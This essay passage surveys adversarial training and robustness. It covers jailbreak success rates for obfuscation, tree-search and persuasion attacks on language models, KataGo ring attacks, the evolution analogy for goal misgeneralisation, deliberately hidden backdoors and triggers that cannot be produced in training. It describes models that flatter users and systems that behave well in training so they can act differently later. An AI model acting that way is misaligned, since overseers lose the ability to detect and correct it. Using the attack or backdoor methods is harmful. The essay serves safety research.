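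| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The two adaptive methods accounted for 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5, even though static obfuscation made up most of the attempts. Iterative rewriting covered only some of the harm categories, so its rates are less comparable than those of the other methods. Successful adaptive attacks usually took only one or two revisions.

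Franco had only ordinary access to the models and could not check which attacks Anthropic used in training, so the differences in the table may not reflect whether the models had trained on each attack. That explanation is plausible, since fixed disguises have circulated for years and developers can easily collect examples, but static obfuscation may also just be a weak method.

Results for smaller models suggest that resistance to obfuscation isn't automatic. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Obfuscated requests produced at least partly harmful answers 62.3% of the time, more than any other kind of attack, but only 7.1% of the answers were fully harmful. The researchers call their rates provisional because they had not yet checked their automatic judge against human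 judgments. Their percentages aren't directly comparable with Franco's because they used different requests and a more lenient standard.

Fable 5.1, the newest of Franco's three models, did worst overall. Persuasion, which had hardly ever worked on Fable 5, was almost as effective against Fable 5.1 as tree search. Some of the change may be due to the newer attacking model Franco used for Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly, whereas persuasion became about 18 times as effective and tree search less than twice as effective. Tree search also became less effective on requests that endanger children. These are good reasons to believe that Fable 5.1 got worse at resisting persuasion, but measuring by how much would require rerunning the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

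The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends more on the voting rule. If two votes out of five are enough to count a reply as harmful, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse. Fable 5 does best under every voting rule.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty replies, which it did in 44% of the attempts in the tree-search and persuasion tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that drew an answer, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). Persuasion success rates still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. Not answering does protect against attacks, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

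### A general rule or a set of patches

Suppose a program stops losing to the ring attack after training. It may have learned a general rule, such as checking whether the stones in a ring have enough room to survive, or it may have learned only responses that work for the particular rings it practised against. The old attacker would fail in either case, so only new attacks can distinguish the two.

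If the program has learned the rule, the attack should still fail when details irrelevant to the rule are changed, and a new attacker should need much more computation to find a weakness. If it has only learned patches for specific attacks, a small variation should make the attack work again.

The Go experiments are mostly evidence that adversarial training protects only against the particular attacks used in training. The clearest evidence is that a separately trained attacker beat the nine-round defence in 81% of games. This attacker started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it never played any of the intermediate defenders. It still found a ring attack, using only 5% as much computation as the defended program. Similarly, the Redwood classifier caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions, but contractors kept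 finding new ones that fooled it.

Some evidence suggests broader learning. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring before and after they changed one stone to break it. Adversarial training had changed the activity in a similar way, mainly in a few parts of one layer, so it may have altered how the network represents rings in general. The separately trained attacker, so successful at 512 visits, won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence may have taught KataGo enough about unfamiliar rings for a longer search to find the right move, though the ninth-round adversary shows that this did not hold for every ring.

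A mixture of the two explanations fits these results better than either alone. Training on examples teaches a rule that also covers some similar cases, and researchers have to measure how far it extends. For images, the rule covers new photographs and new attack programs but not larger or different kinds of changes. For KataGo, it seems to cover some variations on a ring but not others that look just as minor to a person.

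The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Under tree search, the success rate for requests that endanger children fell from 18.6% on Opus 4.8 to 10.2% on Fable 5 and 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Under persuasion, the rate for economic and other crime fell from 4.9% to 0.5% and then rose to 15.7%. If each model relied on one general rule for recognising harmful requests, we would expect the rates for different categories to rise and fall together more than they did. But the models differ in many ways besides their safety training, and the change of attacker complicates the comparison with Fable 5.1.

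Even the low rates for static obfuscation fit both explanations. A model may have learned to work out what a disguised request means and judge that, or it may have learned to refuse requests in well-known disguises. Testing the model on a newly invented disguise would help tell these apart.

The most informative experiment would train several copies of one model, leaving a different kind of attack out of each copy's training. Researchers would then test each copy against the kind left out of its training, and compare its resistance with that of the other copies and of one given no adversarial training. They would also give an adaptive attacker the same budget against every copy. A large improvement on the omitted attacks would suggest that the models had learned a general rule, provided they were not behaving better because they recognised the test.

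### What patching costs an attacker

Patching individual flaws can be worthwhile even if the system never learns a general rule. Most operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a stranger take control, but few people have the skill to find one. Years of repairs have made such attacks difficult, though not impossible. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* uses this comparison to criticise machine learning, where finding a flaw is often easy, but the comparison also illustrates what repeated patching could achieve.

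In Go, the nine-round defence made KataGo harder to beat when it had time to search. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work on one graphics chip). Against the defended program at the same level of search, the separately trained attacker stalled at 4% after 1,400 GPU-days. The final adversary reached 59%, but its training took about 7,300 GPU-days, counting all the earlier rounds, which is more than three times as much as the original adversary needed. The defence did not slow the separately trained attacker when KataGo searched less. At 256 visits, that attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

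Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage, but they think this could change. Defending against any one known attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so a faster way to produce varied attacks would let developers patch many more weaknesses with the same computation. One candidate is latent adversarial training, in which the adversary alters the network's internal activations directly. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, and using defences that keep updating while an attacker looks for a weakness.

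Patching also stops people from reusing an attack. The ring strategy took thousands of GPU-days to discover, but a person could then learn it from game records and use it without any compute. Once KataGo has trained on that strategy, the next attacker has to find a variation, so the compute needed for discovery matters again.

This argument applies only to failures that someone has to search for. Natural shifts, such as fog on a road, occur without an attacker, so making attacks harder won't make them rarer. For these shifts, developers need to know how often the remaining failures will occur in use.

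A modest reduction in the success rate of deliberate misuse can matter a lot if the provider also limits the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, and the provider closes an account after 20 suspicious requests. The attacker then has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. If more training cuts the rate per attempt to 0.8%, that chance falls to 15%. The limit does much less against an attacker who can easily open new accounts, and nothing against one who can practise on a private copy of the model, as the researchers who beat KataGo did.

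## How adversarial training differs from natural selection

Like training, natural selection shapes its products by how well they perform, and it has produced the very capable human mind. Some writers on AI risk take the human case as a warning that a system trained for one goal will end up pursuing a different one. Their critics answer that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately search for situations where the intended goal and its substitutes require different behaviour.

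### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the argument its best-known current form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes according to their inclusive fitness, roughly the number of copies that reach later generations through their carriers' children and other relatives.
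2. The humans who resulted do not pursue fitness as such. They want things that used to go with it, and they go on wanting them where the connection has broken. Lawfare, discussing the book, mentions the craving for ice cream and Doritos. Contraception is the other standard example.
3. Training a neural network is selection in the relevant sense. Gradient descent favours whatever internal changes raise the score, for whatever reason they raise it.
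4. So training a system for a goal need not produce a system that pursues that goal.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents the analogy with natural selection as a warning against the intuitive idea that if we keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way, we will get friendly AIs.

Hardly anyone disputes the fourth step, because it is only the claim that a mismatch is possible. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right and ignored the coin is a non-biological example. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay that rejects almost everything else about the analogy, accepts that a mismatch can occur. People disagree about the stronger claim that the mismatch will be very hard to avoid, even for developers who work to prevent it.

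In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger explains that evolution is meant to illustrate how complicated and accidental the link can be between what training rewards and what a mind wants once it has become much smarter, not to prove the stronger claim by itself. He also argues, without relying on evolution, that selecting for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives whose combined effect happens to be success in training. He says current models show signs of such conflicting drives, and developers' fixes tend to hide the symptoms without removing the causes. He mentions models that researchers have painstakingly gotten to behave as intended, but that stop doing so when users switch to Portuguese.

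### What evolution left out

In 2018 Paul Christiano objected that the third step leaves out most of what a careful developer would do. Evolution involved no attempt to make human motives robust, and he compared it to ordinary machine learning by people who make no effort to prevent failures in new situations. On this view, the human case shows that the problem exists but is a poor guide to how hard it is.

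Developers who want a system to care about some goal can train it in situations where that goal and other likely goals call for different actions. They can also train it in situations where it seems to be unobserved, and use what they learn about its thinking to build harder cases. Christiano called these the most basic versions of such techniques and expected much better ones. A participant in the same discussion agreed that this weakens the analogy to natural selection. He said the remaining disagreement among safety researchers was about what kind of engineering would be enough, and how much of it.

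A hypothetical example shows how much deliberately choosing situations could matter. Suppose an ancestral population contains people who want sex and people who want descendants, and children are always the same type as their parents. Both types have the same number of children, except that a contraceptive plant grows near one person in 1,000, and people of the first type who live near it have none. The first type then averages 0.999 times as many children as the second. If the second type starts as 1% of the population, it takes about 4,600 generations to reach half, or about 115,000 years. If a breeder put the plant near half the population, it would take seven generations.

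The breeder in this example must know that the plant separates the two motives, and both types must already exist. The second type may never have existed for natural selection to favor, because wanting descendants as such requires a concept that a genome has no obvious way to specify.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can shape machine learning deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), he thinks the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human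 abilities. In 2018 he had already said that docility should be much easier to breed for than devotion to one precise goal.

Dog breeding is the closest real case, and it is fairly encouraging. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression. But nobody has bred humans for friendliness, so Christiano's forecast is based on intuition. One researcher who agreed with almost all of his post was quite unsure what such breeding would produce.

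### The processes side by side

Breeding lies between natural selection and adversarial training on most points, though not on the last:

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the environments | Nobody | The breeder, within practical limits | Developers, and an adversary that looks for failures |
| Foresight | None | The breeder has a trait in mind | Developers have a behaviour in mind and can anticipate some failures |
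| What the process alters | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | Genes, as in nature | The network's own parameters |
| Feedback | Number of surviving offspring | The breeder's choice of parents | A score on each example and a correction for every parameter |
| Inspection of internals | None | Very little before modern genetics | Partial |
| Ability of the selector | No selector exists | Far above the animal's | Above, near or below the system's |

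The philosopher Will MacAskill cites several differences between AI training and natural selection as reasons to be more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. Developers can watch a system in a very wide range of environments, including adversarially chosen ones, and look inside it to a limited extent. They can also train it away from a desire for power or replication, which natural selection usually rewarded. Bensinger grants that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but he thinks these tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build AI far more capable than people.

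The rows on feedback and on what the process alters are harder to weigh than they look. A breeder who keeps one puppy from a litter of eight supplies at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), and has to wait for a puppy with the right genes to be born. Each batch of text gives Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters, a separate correction for each parameter. Training can therefore adjust a particular behaviour far more precisely than breeding, which seems to favour the developers.

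Yudkowsky and Soares see the same difference as a reason for concern. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they point out that the human genome has only about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so it has no room for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors also had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. Genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. A large network has much less need for a simple solution, because it can store a vast number of separate patterns that look friendly in the situations it was trained on.

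The precision of gradient descent may make it easier for adversarial training to produce patches instead of a general rule. KataGo's defences are consistent with this, since the program learned to handle some rings of stones but kept losing to others. Using a small network would not fix the problem, because a robust rule may also need the spare capacity, as the image experiments showed.

Another advantage of large networks over genomes is that they can represent the intended goal. Nobody in the ancestral environment had a concept of inclusive fitness, so no mutation could attach a motive to it. Language models start by learning to predict huge amounts of human writing. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this gives them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. The supplement to *If Anyone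 Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to this kind of argument that a model need not become drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Understanding honesty does not make a system honest, but it means that well-chosen training examples could reinforce honesty, which evolution could not do with fitness.

### Arms races in nature

Predators, parasites and competitors also search for weaknesses, and they evolve as their victims do. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the owners feed the chick as their own. Some host species have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong, while cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like their hosts'. For nearly all of a host's ancestors, feeding whatever hatched in the nest meant feeding their own young. The cuckoo exploits this proxy, much as relocating the coin exposes the proxy a trained agent has learned.

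This arms race has made some hosts better at recognising eggs, but they seem to have gained no general concern for their own descendants. Reed warblers still feed cuckoo chicks several times their own size. As with KataGo, pressure from one kind of attack produced little beyond a defence against that attack.

Arms races can also undo the defences they produce. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, which lets them kill neighbours that lack the antidote. Once only bacteria with the antidote are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that have stopped making it become more common. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and when it has disappeared, the population is vulnerable to the same toxin again. In adversarial training, developers can avoid this cycle by keeping old attacks in the training data.

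Human motives offer a rough test of whether adversaries make a motive more robust. Our ancestors faced many things that could kill them, including enemies who planned to do it, but no animal that aimed to trick them out of having children. People's avoidance of death now seems much more robust than their interest in leaving descendants. Someone who readily uses contraception will still jump out of the way of a car and get screened for heart disease. This fits the idea that adversaries make a motive robust, but frequency alone could also explain much of the difference, because our ancestors faced danger more often than they faced situations that separated sex from reproduction.

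A counterexample is the spread of ideas that work against reproduction. Ideas pass from person to person as well as from parent to child, so an ideal of lifelong celibacy can spread through preaching even though its followers leave no children. Humans have lived with such ideas for a long time without developing a strong, general desire for reproductive fitness. A critic of the comparison between adversarial training and evolution concluded that the adversaries developers use in training might be just as limited compared with the adversaries and natural shifts that an AI system will meet in use.

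Adversaries also exist in nature, but they aren't rewarded for exposing the gap between what an animal wants and what would serve its fitness. A cuckoo succeeds by getting its chicks fed, and a preacher's ideal by winning converts, though either may expose such a gap in the process. In adversarial training, developers can reward the adversary for finding exactly the gap they care about, and then train on what it finds.

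The objection still has some force. Developers have to state the property and recognise violations, and people chose the harmful goals that OpenAI's automated attacker pursued. An adversary with the right aim can also search too narrowly, as happened in Go.

### Traits that nobody monitors

A MIRI employee responded to the breeding comparison with the example of a tiger's coat. Tigers hunt by stealth in green vegetation, yet they look bright orange to humans. Their prey are bad at telling orange from green, so selection hid tigers from their prey but had almost no effect on how they look to animals with better colour vision.

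Developers may likewise be blind to some properties of their systems. Training shapes the behaviour they measure, while other properties can drift in any direction. This drift may do no harm until conditions change and a neglected property starts to matter, as a tiger's colour does once human hunters are looking for it. The MIRI employee added that dog breeders start with an animal whose traits vary within fairly narrow and familiar limits, whereas a neural network is much less constrained.

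Even breeders who know their animals get side effects. Breeding pugs and bulldogs for their faces also gave them trouble breathing. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* mentions potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. AI developers have had similar surprises. *IABIED Book Review* describes how the human ratings used to train chatbots rewarded agreeableness more than sincerity, to a degree that most engineers apparently hadn't anticipated. This produced a wave of models that flattered their users.

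Adversarial training partly addresses this problem, because an adversary can examine traits that the ordinary score ignores. For the tiger, one added observer who sees orange would be enough. Once developers know about flattery, they can write conversations in which agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth, and reward the truthful reply. But somebody has to notice the trait first, or build an adversary general enough to find it. Several adversaries with different methods would help, provided they don't all miss the same traits.

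Another reply questions how freely the unmonitored traits can vary. Training is not equally likely to produce every system that would pass a given set of tests, so counting those systems is misleading, even if there are a vast number of them and most are nothing like what the developers intended, as the tiger argument suggests. Neural networks are biased towards simple functions, which correspond to larger regions of parameter settings. Gradient descent is therefore more likely to find a simple function than one of the many contorted ones that fit the same data. Developers can also specify billions of pairs of inputs and outputs, which gives them far more control than breeders, who could not breed a dog to speak fluent English.

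The MIRI employee accepted that the bias towards simplicity is real but doubted that it is strong enough to remove the problem. More fundamentally, the simplest function that fits the data may be the wrong one, as the critic who raised the bias also recognised. In CoinRun, running to the right was probably simpler than looking for the coin. The bias then favours the mistake until developers add levels that rule it out. This makes the choice of training examples more important, and the adversary's purpose is to choose them well.

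### Whether the human case is evidence at all

Quintin Pope goes further than Christiano and argues that developers should learn nothing from the analogy. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods for keeping AI safe stop working, but he also applies the same reasoning to goals.

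Pope points out that human minds come from two nested processes. Natural selection acts on genomes, and each genome builds a brain that learns for itself. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. In other animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Pope estimates that once human culture could pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. He sees no comparable waste of learning in AI development, where most of the computation goes directly into training one large model.

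This structure also changes what the human example illustrates. Pope argues that a modern person is a new training run, whereas the usual account holds that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one, where they misbehave. Each brain learns from its own experiences and rewards, and it learns different things in a world full of ice cream than it would have on the savannah. Comparing two systems trained on different data tells us little about how one trained system will behave in a new situation.

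He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other companies don't need to study those explosions, because they can leave out the landmines. Likewise, he argues, no sensible developer would build a learning system whose rewards never mention the developer's goals, let it learn a billion times as much as the process that supervises it, and never intervene.

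Pope is right that contraception and ice cream are poor examples of goal misgeneralisation, strictly defined. They look more like the result of a faulty reward. The brain's rewards for sweetness and sex matched fitness well enough in the ancestral environment and then stopped matching it, just as a reward for touching the wall in CoinRun would go wrong once the coin moved. Developers face the same danger, so Pope goes too far in dismissing the human case entirely. Defenders of the analogy also argue that the degree of control doesn't matter, because their concern is that humans in a very unfamiliar environment don't behave as they would if they had evolved there.

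Other critics reject the first premise, denying that natural selection ever selected for fitness. Consider a breeder who likes light-coloured moths and owns 100 of them, with a colour gene that has a light and a dark version. There are 36 moths with two light versions, 48 with one of each and 16 with two dark versions. The breeder breeds only the moths that look light enough, which are all 36 of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. Each passes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45. The dark version goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

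The breeder selected for lightness, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was. The calculation is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths thrived in England's sooty industrial cities, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner.

On this view, people still mostly pursue what selection favoured in their ancestors, such as caring for their children. Foragers already limited the size of their families, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, so contraception didn't suddenly break the link between human behaviour and reproduction. Unlike nature, a developer can keep selecting for the same thing throughout training, so these critics expect AI systems to stay closer to their training goal than humans have stayed to reproductive fitness.

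This is a reasonable correction to the first premise, but it leaves a different worry. If selection reliably produces the trait it favours, developers need to know which trait that is. The engineers who trained chatbots on human ratings thought they were selecting for good answers, but they were partly selecting for flattery.

Boudry and Friederich take the middle position that processes can be more or less Darwinian. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Dog breeding satisfies all three, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, while competition in the wild usually favours selfish ones. AI development may satisfy the conditions too, but designers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and decide which models to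 release.

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI developers will favour selfish and power-seeking systems because it meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome depends on what the selectors want. Airlines compete fiercely, for example, but flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. Boudry and Friederich accept that the opacity of neural networks matters for safety, but they don't think it makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness, since breeders chose which animals and plants to keep long before anyone knew about DNA.

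Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and armies may want lethal AI. AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would come under blind selection again, which they consider dangerous. They also accept that a system with selfish goals might work out how people were selecting it and hide those goals, but they point out that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain.

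### When the system is as capable as its selector

Dog breeders have always been much more intelligent than dogs, so breeding is a weak guide to training systems that match or exceed their developers' intelligence. Natural selection is no guide to this case at all, because it has no selector. A gentle dog has also never been able to replace its owner with a more generous one, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do with that much power.

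Christiano answers that developers don't have to supervise such a system alone, because they will already have built a slightly less capable one that can help them construct difficult situations and judge the results. He expects ability to grow gradually during training. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to imagine a much larger gap in ability between the system in training and its overseers, which Christiano considers unrealistic.

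Bensinger thinks gradual progress helps less than this suggests. Suppose a ruler gives a general one more soldier each day. The army grows slowly, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's loyalty before then is weak evidence about what he will do afterwards. Christiano's helper would have to simulate that day convincingly in training.

Facts about dogs or human ancestors can't settle this disagreement. The human case shows that selection for performance can leave a capable mind with other goals when nobody tries to separate those goals from the intended one. It doesn't show how often this will happen when developers do try. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on the analogy to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars when direct information about that war is available. Experiments on trained systems provide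 the direct information here, and even small ones are more useful than the analogy. In the cheese mazes, for example, when the original levels never separated the goal from the proxy, the adversary helped only if it could move the cheese.

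## Failures whose trigger cannot be produced in training

An adversary may know exactly what input would make a system fail and still be unable to produce that input. In the cheese mazes, the adversary could produce it by moving the cheese. Other inputs can't be produced because nobody can compute them, or because they depend on events that haven't happened yet.

### Recognising a condition and producing it

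Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes a few minutes with a pencil, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying. The gap widens quickly for larger numbers. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public challenge to find the prime factors of large numbers. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two factors, which Weis found in September with the AI model Claude. The computation took about 30 GPU-years, according to the online tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026), but a laptop can check the result almost instantly.

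Paul Christiano used this gap to describe a system that ordinary adversarial training could not correct. The system behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same challenge. Even with a full description of this rule, an adversary can't write a triggering input without factoring the number. Trial and error is hopeless, and gradient-guided search does no better, because the check returns only yes or no, with no indication of how close a guess came. But someone may eventually publish the factors, and the system could then encounter them in use.

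In Christiano's earlier argument, each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, but a cleverer search might still succeed. When the trigger cannot be produced in training, even complete knowledge of the system doesn't help.

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, points out that RSA-2048 is one of many cases, since a system can make its bad behaviour depend on any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. He is mainly concerned with systems that behave well in training so that they can behave differently later, which would have a reason to choose such a condition.

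The trigger could be a date, such as the year 2030. An adversary can easily type "2030" at the top of a document. But a system that has read much of the web could also judge the date from the events, products and people a document mentions, and nobody can yet write the news of 2030 accurately.

His other example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed. This matters if developers require the adversary only to prove that a triggering input exists, not to produce one. The adversary could do this for RSA-2048, because mathematicians know that the number has factors, but not for the Riemann hypothesis. A commenter on the RSA example suggested another trigger, a text whose SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit fingerprint computed from the text) is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody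 has proved it.

### Which of these triggers now exist

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A system from 2019 with this trigger could now encounter it in use, although no adversary at the time could have shown its developers the failure. Anyone training a system today can test it on the proof. The original is 17 million lines long, but Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a version of 76,000 lines (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

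Developers can therefore repeat their tests whenever a new trigger becomes available. This takes little effort, but it only helps if they run the tests before the deployed system encounters the trigger. A system that reads the web might encounter a famous proof within hours of its publication.

Nobody had published the factors of RSA-2048 by early December 2026. *Is RSA broken?* lists RSA-896 as the largest challenge number factored so far and estimates that factoring RSA-2048 by the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. The estimate is an extrapolation, and better methods could change it. AI agents at Google DeepMind recently found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys, but *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

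On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems, which may or may not include RSA. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that neither the companies nor the US government have disclosed whether the weaknesses break anything completely.

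If one laboratory factored RSA-2048 in secret, only that laboratory's adversary could produce Christiano's trigger. His argument would still hold if the factors were made public, because the trigger could instead be the factors of a larger number or the solution to a different puzzle.

### What cryptography proves about hidden backdoors

Christiano's adversary knows what the trigger is, but a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) can be impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for some classifiers, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard.

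In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

Formally, honest training produces a classifier h, and dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ together with a key. For any input x, the key makes it easy to compute a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from h. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The results depend on how much the inspector can see:

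| | Inspector can only submit inputs | Inspector sees all the parameters and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which classifiers | Any | Those trained by a method called random Fourier features, with a preliminary result for simple one-layer networks |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard; the one-layer result assumes a different hard problem |
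| Result | No efficient algorithm finds even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ | No efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one |

Under the first result, even someone who has seen many working triggers can't make a new one without the key. This matters for adversarial training because leaked examples would not help an adversary generate more.

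The theorem also limits how well robustness can be certified. Suppose a future training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, the backdoored classifier would look perfectly robust even though every input had an adversarial example close by. No efficient test could certify the robust classifier and reject the backdoored one.

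The assumptions look sound for now, even after a year in which AI models found many results in cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers. Its new quantum attack applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure and is far from practical. The panel assessed encryption, not backdoors, but the second column of the table relies on the hardness of closely related problems. The first column requires only that some secure signature scheme exist, so a flaw in a scheme now in use would not overturn it.

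These theorems rule out a general inspection method that is both efficient and certain to find every backdoor. They concern backdoors that a trainer hides on purpose. They don't show that gradient descent ever produces anything similar by itself, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways to do this, including these two. The bank could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. This would block the backdoors in the second column, which work by tampering with those numbers, but it requires much more computation from the company and doesn't help a bank that also relies on the company's expertise to choose the procedure. The bank could instead train the finished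 classifier a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the backdoors in the first column can survive gradient descent.

The bank's last option is to add random noise to each application before classifying it. If the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, it will probably mask the change. But the bank has to know roughly how large the change is. A company that expects the noise can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, and the noise needed to mask that change might make the classifier useless on unaltered applications.

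Shafi Goldwasser and other colleagues later found stronger guarantees for some tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). For example, suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and a model gives it everywhere except at 7, where a backdoor makes it return 0 instead of 21. The defender picks a random number, say 50, and gives the model 57 (7 + 50) and 50 instead of 7. The model returns 171 and 150, which differ by 21. The model never receives the trigger, so the backdoor has no effect.

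This works because a known pattern relates the right answers for different inputs. The theorems cover cases where the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or some other well-structured functions. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern for recognising horses or answering questions helpfully.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a defender who doesn't need to produce the trigger in advance, only to recognise it when it arrives. An attacker alters a function on one randomly chosen input. The defender is given the altered function and an input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They prove that the defender can succeed efficiently whenever the original function comes from a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. For the much larger class of all functions that reasonably small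 circuits can compute, they prove that efficient defence is impossible under strong cryptographic assumptions. Large neural networks trained on ordinary data fall somewhere between these cases, and no theoretical result yet shows where.

### Describing the input instead of constructing it

Christiano's own reply to the RSA example is relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier. The adversary may submit a pseudo-input, a description such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of an actual input. An overseer judges how the system would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the system if the overseer expects unacceptable behaviour.

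Unacceptable behaviour here means roughly what Christiano calls a malign failure. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. The standard must be one a capable system can always meet without becoming much harder to train.

The descriptions also need limits. Any system, however safe, would fail on "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", because that description assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal. Christiano therefore wanted a set of descriptions on which a system could always behave acceptably without much difficulty. If the system did behave unacceptably on any of them, the adversary should be able to find one easily.

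Hubinger replaces the fixed limits with a weight for how likely each description is to come true. If x is an input in deployment, α(x) means that x fits the description α, and C(x) means that the system behaves unacceptably on x, the penalty is

P( α(x) ) · P( C(x) | α(x) )

The first factor is the probability that a described situation arises in use. The second is the probability of unacceptable behaviour given that it does. The overseer estimates both, and the adversary looks for the description with the largest product. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

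| Description α | Chance that an input fits | Chance of unacceptable behaviour if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a million | 90% | 0.0000009 |
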